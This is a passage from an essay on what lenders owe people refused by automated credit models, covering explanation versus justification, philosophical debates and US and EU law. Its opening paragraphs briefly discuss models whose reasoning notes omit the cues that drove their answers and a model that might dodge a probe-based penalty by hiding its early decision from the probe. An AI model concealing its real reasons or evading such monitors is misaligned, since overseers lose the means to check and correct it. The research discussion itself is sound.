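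Hiding a model's reasoning notes from graders removes one pressure on the notes but doesn't make them complete. When researchers at Anthropic rewarded a model only for choosing the answers that cues pointed to, without scoring its reasoning, it seldom mentioned the cues. Training a model to give answers that sound reasonable may also affect its notes, because the same network writes both.

Developers who know what the correct report is can reward accuracy instead, as Plunkett and colleagues did. For a bank's model, they would first have to establish what influenced its decision, for example by comparing pairs of files. Esakkiraja and colleagues propose penalising a model when a probe can confidently predict its decision before it reasons. They haven't tried this, and a model might avoid the penalty by representing its early decision in a form the probe can't detect.

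The letter has to be clear and polite, so people will judge how it reads, and the model will be trained on those judgements. The bank can at least keep the model's notes out of that training. The manager can then compare the letter with a second account of the refusal, written under less pressure to please.

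## What is owed to people affected by an automated decision

If the manager compares files and examines the model's notes, she may discover what produced a refusal. She still has to decide whether the bank should tell the applicant which factors led to the refusal, give him a sound justification for it, or do both.

When the factors that produced a decision also justify it, one letter can both explain and justify the decision. To see which of the two a bank owes an applicant when the explanation and the justification differ, suppose that he does earn 18,000, so the bank could defend a refusal on that ground. But the model refuses him because of his postcode, and would have approved him at an address across town.

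### Justification without explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, hold that what matters to people in his position is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They reason in four steps:

1. An explanation should give the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker.
2. Nobody can extract these from a very complex model. Methods such as LIME promise them but deliver only an approximation, built after the decision.
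3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can find through moral reasoning without opening up the model.
4. So people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

The argument doesn't depend on whether a model has motivating reasons in the full sense, because the second step would apply equally to causes.

Babic and colleagues give the example of Steve, whose loan application a model rejects. LIME approximates the model with a simple linear one, whose weights would differ between Steve and another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere.

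Another popular method, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who share a taxi. If Alice books it, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs 10 more. If Bob books it, his ride costs 15 and adding Alice costs 5. Alice's share is the average of what she adds in each order, (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50, and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50. In a loan model, inputs such as income and postcode take the place of the passengers. The shares add up to the total, but they come from a rule for dividing credit, not from a record of the computation.

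These are good objections to treating an approximation as a full explanation, but they don't show that the factors behind a refusal can't be discovered. When the manager changes only the postcode and runs the real model again, she learns something about what the output depended on, even if she knows little about the network.

For the third step, Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal. An American appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, even if she suspects that something else influenced him. Babic and colleagues allow exceptions, such as evidence of a bribe. The census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a reasonable rationale because it seemed contrived, suggests that the exceptions go beyond bribery.

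They also argue that people can trust something without understanding it, and that learning how it works can reduce their trust. People trust paracetamol, for example, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. But if a simple, transparent formula for allocating donated organs weighed all the right factors and also marked down anyone who drives a red sports car, learning how it worked would make people trust it less.

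Justifying a decision means examining its benefits and harms, the process behind it, or both. Babic and colleagues give another example, in which the first 50 places in a queue for kidneys go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties. Tom, one of the Black patients, is in place 57. It is hard to see how need, likely benefit or fairness could justify this order. If a coin flip had produced it, someone could at least argue that the process was neutral, although Babic and colleagues think chance is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. They don't settle whether the process or the outcome matters more.

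### When the sound ground played no part

Someone at the bank could write the man a letter that seems to pass this test. The letter would cite his low income, which is a good reason to refuse him. If a justification needs only normative reasons, it is hard to say what the letter lacks.

Babic and colleagues can still criticise a misleading explanation. They accept that an account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads, and they include loans among the decisions that need justifying. They can also compare cases. Suppose 400 people who each earn 18,000 apply for the same loan, 200 from a poorer district and 200 from another, with otherwise similar files. The model refuses 160 people from the poorer district and 40 from the other. The bank could cite low income in all 200 refusal letters, but low income can't justify treating the two groups differently.

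This reply makes explanatory reasons relevant again, because we can't judge whether a process is fair without knowing what it responds to. We object to the organ formula only because we know about the sports car. Similarly, a justification for the bank's process would have to defend the use of postcodes, and nobody will try to defend it unless somebody has found out that the model uses them.

*Explainability Through Systematicity* makes the related argument that even principled justifications aren't enough if a system produces a new principle for every output, and that the principles should be consistent, coherent and as few as possible. The bank's letters would fail this test if low income disqualified people only in one district. But the applicant can't apply the test himself, because he sees only his own letter.

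If only the manager or a regulator learns about the postcode, and the applicant just gets a short letter about income, he is left with a false idea of his situation. An auditor can find the difference between the districts in the bank's records and order a correction, which would protect future applicants. But this man might take a second job to raise his income, apply again and be refused again. He also couldn't object to the use of his postcode, the one objection that would have helped him.

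| What the letter gives | What he can do with it | What he still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Only the factor that decided the outcome: his postcode | Object to the use of postcodes | Whether the bank has another defence |
| Only a sound justification: his income is low | Check the figure and dispute its importance | That a higher income might not help |
| Both, with the role of each | Dispute the real ground and judge the other one | How the bank treated other applicants |

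Respect also matters here. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people who cause harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck alone owes the parents more than an eyewitness report. He should explain his conduct from his own point of view and assure them that he took care. For Kiener, answering means giving justificatory reasons rather than listing causes. It includes explaining one's motivation and the good one saw in what one did.

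If the bank had a duty to guard against the harm of wrongly refusing a loan, its staff must answer for that harm, whatever the model can or can't do. Citing a reason that played no part in the decision doesn't count as answering for it. Babic and colleagues point out that a parent who asks why a child threw a rock at a window wants to know why the child thought this was acceptable, not how the child's arm moved. The parent also wants the child's real reason, and a clever excuse invented on the spot wouldn't satisfy them.

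A bank that refuses a man's application because of his postcode owes him both an explanation of the decision and a justification for it. The explanation needn't describe the neural network, only the factors that made the difference. If the bank can't defend refusing people for their postcode, it should reconsider the application, because rewording the refusal letter won't correct the decision.

### Maclure and Da Silva on public reason

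Others argue for explanation on political grounds. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* proposes Rawlsian public reason as a standard for organisations that use algorithms. In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued that this standard supports a legal duty for organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. People can scrutinise a decision only if they can know its reasons, and engineers can't translate a segment of an opaque system's code into justifications in ordinary language.

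Requiring public reasons for automated decisions extends Rawls's idea of public reason, which didn't cover letters from banks. It also faces the objection that human minds are opaque too. Maclure answers that this objection compares an isolated brain with an isolated network. Judges and officials work within institutions, where hearings, written decisions and reviews make up for what any one person can't explain. He thinks nothing similar makes up for the opacity of AI.

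Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the focus on institutions but uses it to argue against Maclure. Medicine already has institutions that assess treatments nobody fully understands, such as lithium. Before a new tool reaches a patient, it may have to pass an ethics board, clinical trials, a safety review and a decision about public funding. Doctors must then follow professional standards when they use it. These stages provide reasons for using the tool and let people challenge those reasons, without anyone having to explain how the tool works.

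Da Silva reads the demand for explanation in two ways. It could mean that people must know how a system reaches its outputs, but public reason has never required people to know how drugs work. Or it could mean that someone must justify using the system, and an opaque but thoroughly tested system can meet that requirement. On the second reading, Maclure's argument isn't an objection to opaque systems.

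Suppose a diagnostic tool has long worked well on diverse populations and new data, and a SHAP analysis then gives an odd account of which inputs mattered. Da Silva would investigate further but keep the tool in use, because withdrawing it could leave patients worse off. Da Silva limits the argument to medical systems, especially lower-risk ones, and wants stronger reviews than many countries now have.

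Even within medicine, people disagree about what a fair procedure requires. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed that rationing decisions should be public, rest on grounds that the people affected can accept as relevant, and be open to appeal, with regulation to guarantee these conditions. Da Silva thinks opaque AI can meet them. *"Just" accuracy?* uses the same framework to argue that fairness in allocating medical resources requires explainability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend.

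Da Silva's argument is weaker when applied to loans. In a drug trial, researchers can compare patients who got the drug with patients who didn't. A bank sees whether the people it approved repay, but it usually doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses good borrowers from one district can therefore look accurate in the bank's records. Also, a patient and her doctor both want her to recover, whereas a bank may be content to lose some good customers if this saves money elsewhere.

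### Koskinen and Peters on opaque outputs

Da Silva would accept an opaque system without an explanation of each output. One dispute about science is whether explanations made after the fact could themselves serve as public justification. Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between researchers, which is rational only if a researcher can describe, on request, the basis for classifying the data. A researcher who uses an opaque system can't do this, so she can't take informed responsibility for the value-laden choices in the classification. Koskinen doesn't think explainable AI methods solve the problem, because they don't enable other researchers to check whether those choices are acceptable.

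Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies to Koskinen with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. The neuroradiologist points to plaques in one region of the brain, describes her training on thousands of scans, and reports that her earlier diagnoses were very accurate. Those are strong public reasons for her conclusion, although neither she nor anyone else can be sure what went on in her mind. If Koskinen requires a complete account of what determined a conclusion, nobody could trust human scientists either. If Koskinen doesn't require one, an AI system could offer the same sort of justification by highlighting features of the image and reporting its training and accuracy.

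Peters adds that developers can test whether the features an explanation highlights affected the decision, for instance by hiding or changing them, and can compare several explanation methods. No single method is foolproof, but agreement between several is good evidence that an explanation is faithful. He requires explanations to be sufficiently faithful, not perfectly so.

The comparison with human minds is limited. Peters's reply to Koskinen requires only that human thinking be opaque to some degree, and in an earlier paper, *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, he denied that human and AI decisions are equally opaque.

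The neuroradiologist's reasons also serve two purposes, explaining how the doctor reached the diagnosis and providing evidence for it. Another doctor can look at the plaques and judge whether they indicate Alzheimer's, whatever made the first doctor notice them. A highlighted image from a system shows which features led to the output, but someone still has to judge whether those features support the diagnosis. In the loan case, the tests Peters recommends could establish that the postcode lowered the man's chances. The public could then assess that finding, but it wouldn't justify the refusal. Peters is right that an explanation made afterwards can support public scrutiny, provided somebody has tested it.

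### Why an accurate system may not give better decisions

Some philosophers would settle these disputes by results. If an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than one people can understand, they see no reason to prefer the understandable one. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends securing the benefits people hope to get from explanations by evaluating automated decisions on their outcomes.

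In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to want explanations. A person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's advice, and people are bad at judging when to follow it. In one study he cites, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases. In another study, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

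Explanations don't reliably fix this. Buijsman reports that showing people which features mattered has usually made little difference. He thinks current methods fail because they don't help people understand the system, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce overreliance. His first argument therefore has little evidence behind it, but his second is more convincing. Mistakes can be corrected only if somebody notices them, and the person refused often has the motive and the information to notice one. That person may agree with the bank about every fact in the file and dispute only its reasoning, which they can't do without knowing what the reasoning was.

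Buijsman concludes that people need to be able to explain the final decision, not the system. He describes a health insurer whose system pays claims that score highly and passes the others to an employee, who decides without seeing the system's advice. Nobody needs an explanation for a paid claim, and every rejection comes from an employee who can explain it.

A bank could do the same, but the postcode could still affect which applications pass the first stage. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants come from each district, and the officer approves half of the files that reach her from each one.

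| | Poorer district | Across town |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 300 | 800 |
| Passed to the officer | 700 | 200 |
| Approved by the officer | 350 | 100 |
| Refused | 350 | 100 |

The officer treats both districts alike and can give an honest reason for each refusal. But people from the poorer district are three and a half times as likely to end up without a loan, because she reviews a larger share of their applications. A full answer to the man would have to include how his file reached her.

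### Whom reason-giving serves

Lawyers have long required officials to give reasons, and Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes behind the practice:

- **Better decisions.** People who expect to give reasons tend to decide more slowly and carefully.
- **Due process.** Someone who knows the grounds for a decision can prepare a challenge, and a court can review it.
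- **Human agency.** Giving reasons treats the person affected as someone capable of judging them, and lets the decision-maker act as a rational agent.
- **Authority.** People accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

They argue that explanations from a machine serve only the last purpose well. Giving reasons works mainly by restraining a human decision-maker, who cares about her reputation and may change her mind when she can't find a respectable reason for her decision. A program that produces an explanation for a finished decision is under no such pressure. The explanation may make the applicant more willing to accept a refusal without improving the decision itself, and language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce. Babic and colleagues recognise a similar danger in justifications, which an organisation can use to placate people.

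This objection is serious for the letter about low income, because that letter would lead the man to accept a decision he might have challenged. It is weaker against an accurate account of the factors. Reading "Your postcode lowered your score" would help him prepare a challenge, whether a person or a program wrote it, and would probably make him see the bank as less authoritative. Having to send such letters could also restrain the people who choose, train and approve the model, in which case the pressure that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe would act on them before the model makes its decisions.

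*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions whether the decision-maker has to supply the reason if others can find it through outside scrutiny. This suggests that the bank should base its letter on the manager's tests, not on what the model writes about itself.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns someone down to either state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

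Regulation B therefore requires explanatory reasons. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If it uses a scoring system, it must disclose a principal factor even when the applicant may not see how that factor relates to creditworthiness. A letter citing only low income would break this rule if the postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, even if low income would have been a good reason to refuse. A letter citing the postcode could comply, and might also give the man evidence that the bank had broken another law, such as the ban on racial discrimination in lending.

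The rule is slightly easier to evade when a person makes the decision. The commentary then requires the stated reasons to relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed, and the original loan officer did review the applicant's income. But the regulation still requires the *principal* reasons, and income wasn't one of them.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a circular stating that lenders can't use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons when they deny credit. The circular interprets a requirement already in Regulation B, so withdrawing the circular would leave the requirement in place.

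The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted these words in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

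This is again a demand for explanatory reasons, but in terms a person can follow. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The loan applicant would need to know that the model would have approved him at an address across town. The bank might prefer to tell him that the model would have approved him on an income of 90,000, which could also be true but would hide the effect of his address, which mattered most.

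Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with advice from an AI system, in most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing someone's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

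Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in a different chapter, but Article 86 relies on the same high-risk classification, so people may not be able to use Article 86 fully before then.

| Rule | What the applicant can ask for | Kind of reason |
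|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal factors the lender actually considered or scored | Explanatory |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to his data | Explanatory |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanatory for the system's role, less clear for the main elements |

The "main elements" could be the factors that produced the decision or the grounds the organisation officially based it on. If a court accepted the second reading, a bank might satisfy that part of Article 86 with the letter about low income, but it would still have to describe what the model did.

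Under all three rules, the organisation's answer is a public reason, because the organisation gives it to the person affected. But none of the rules requires it to be a good justification. If the bank admits that it used the man's postcode, he will have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, to argue that it shouldn't have.
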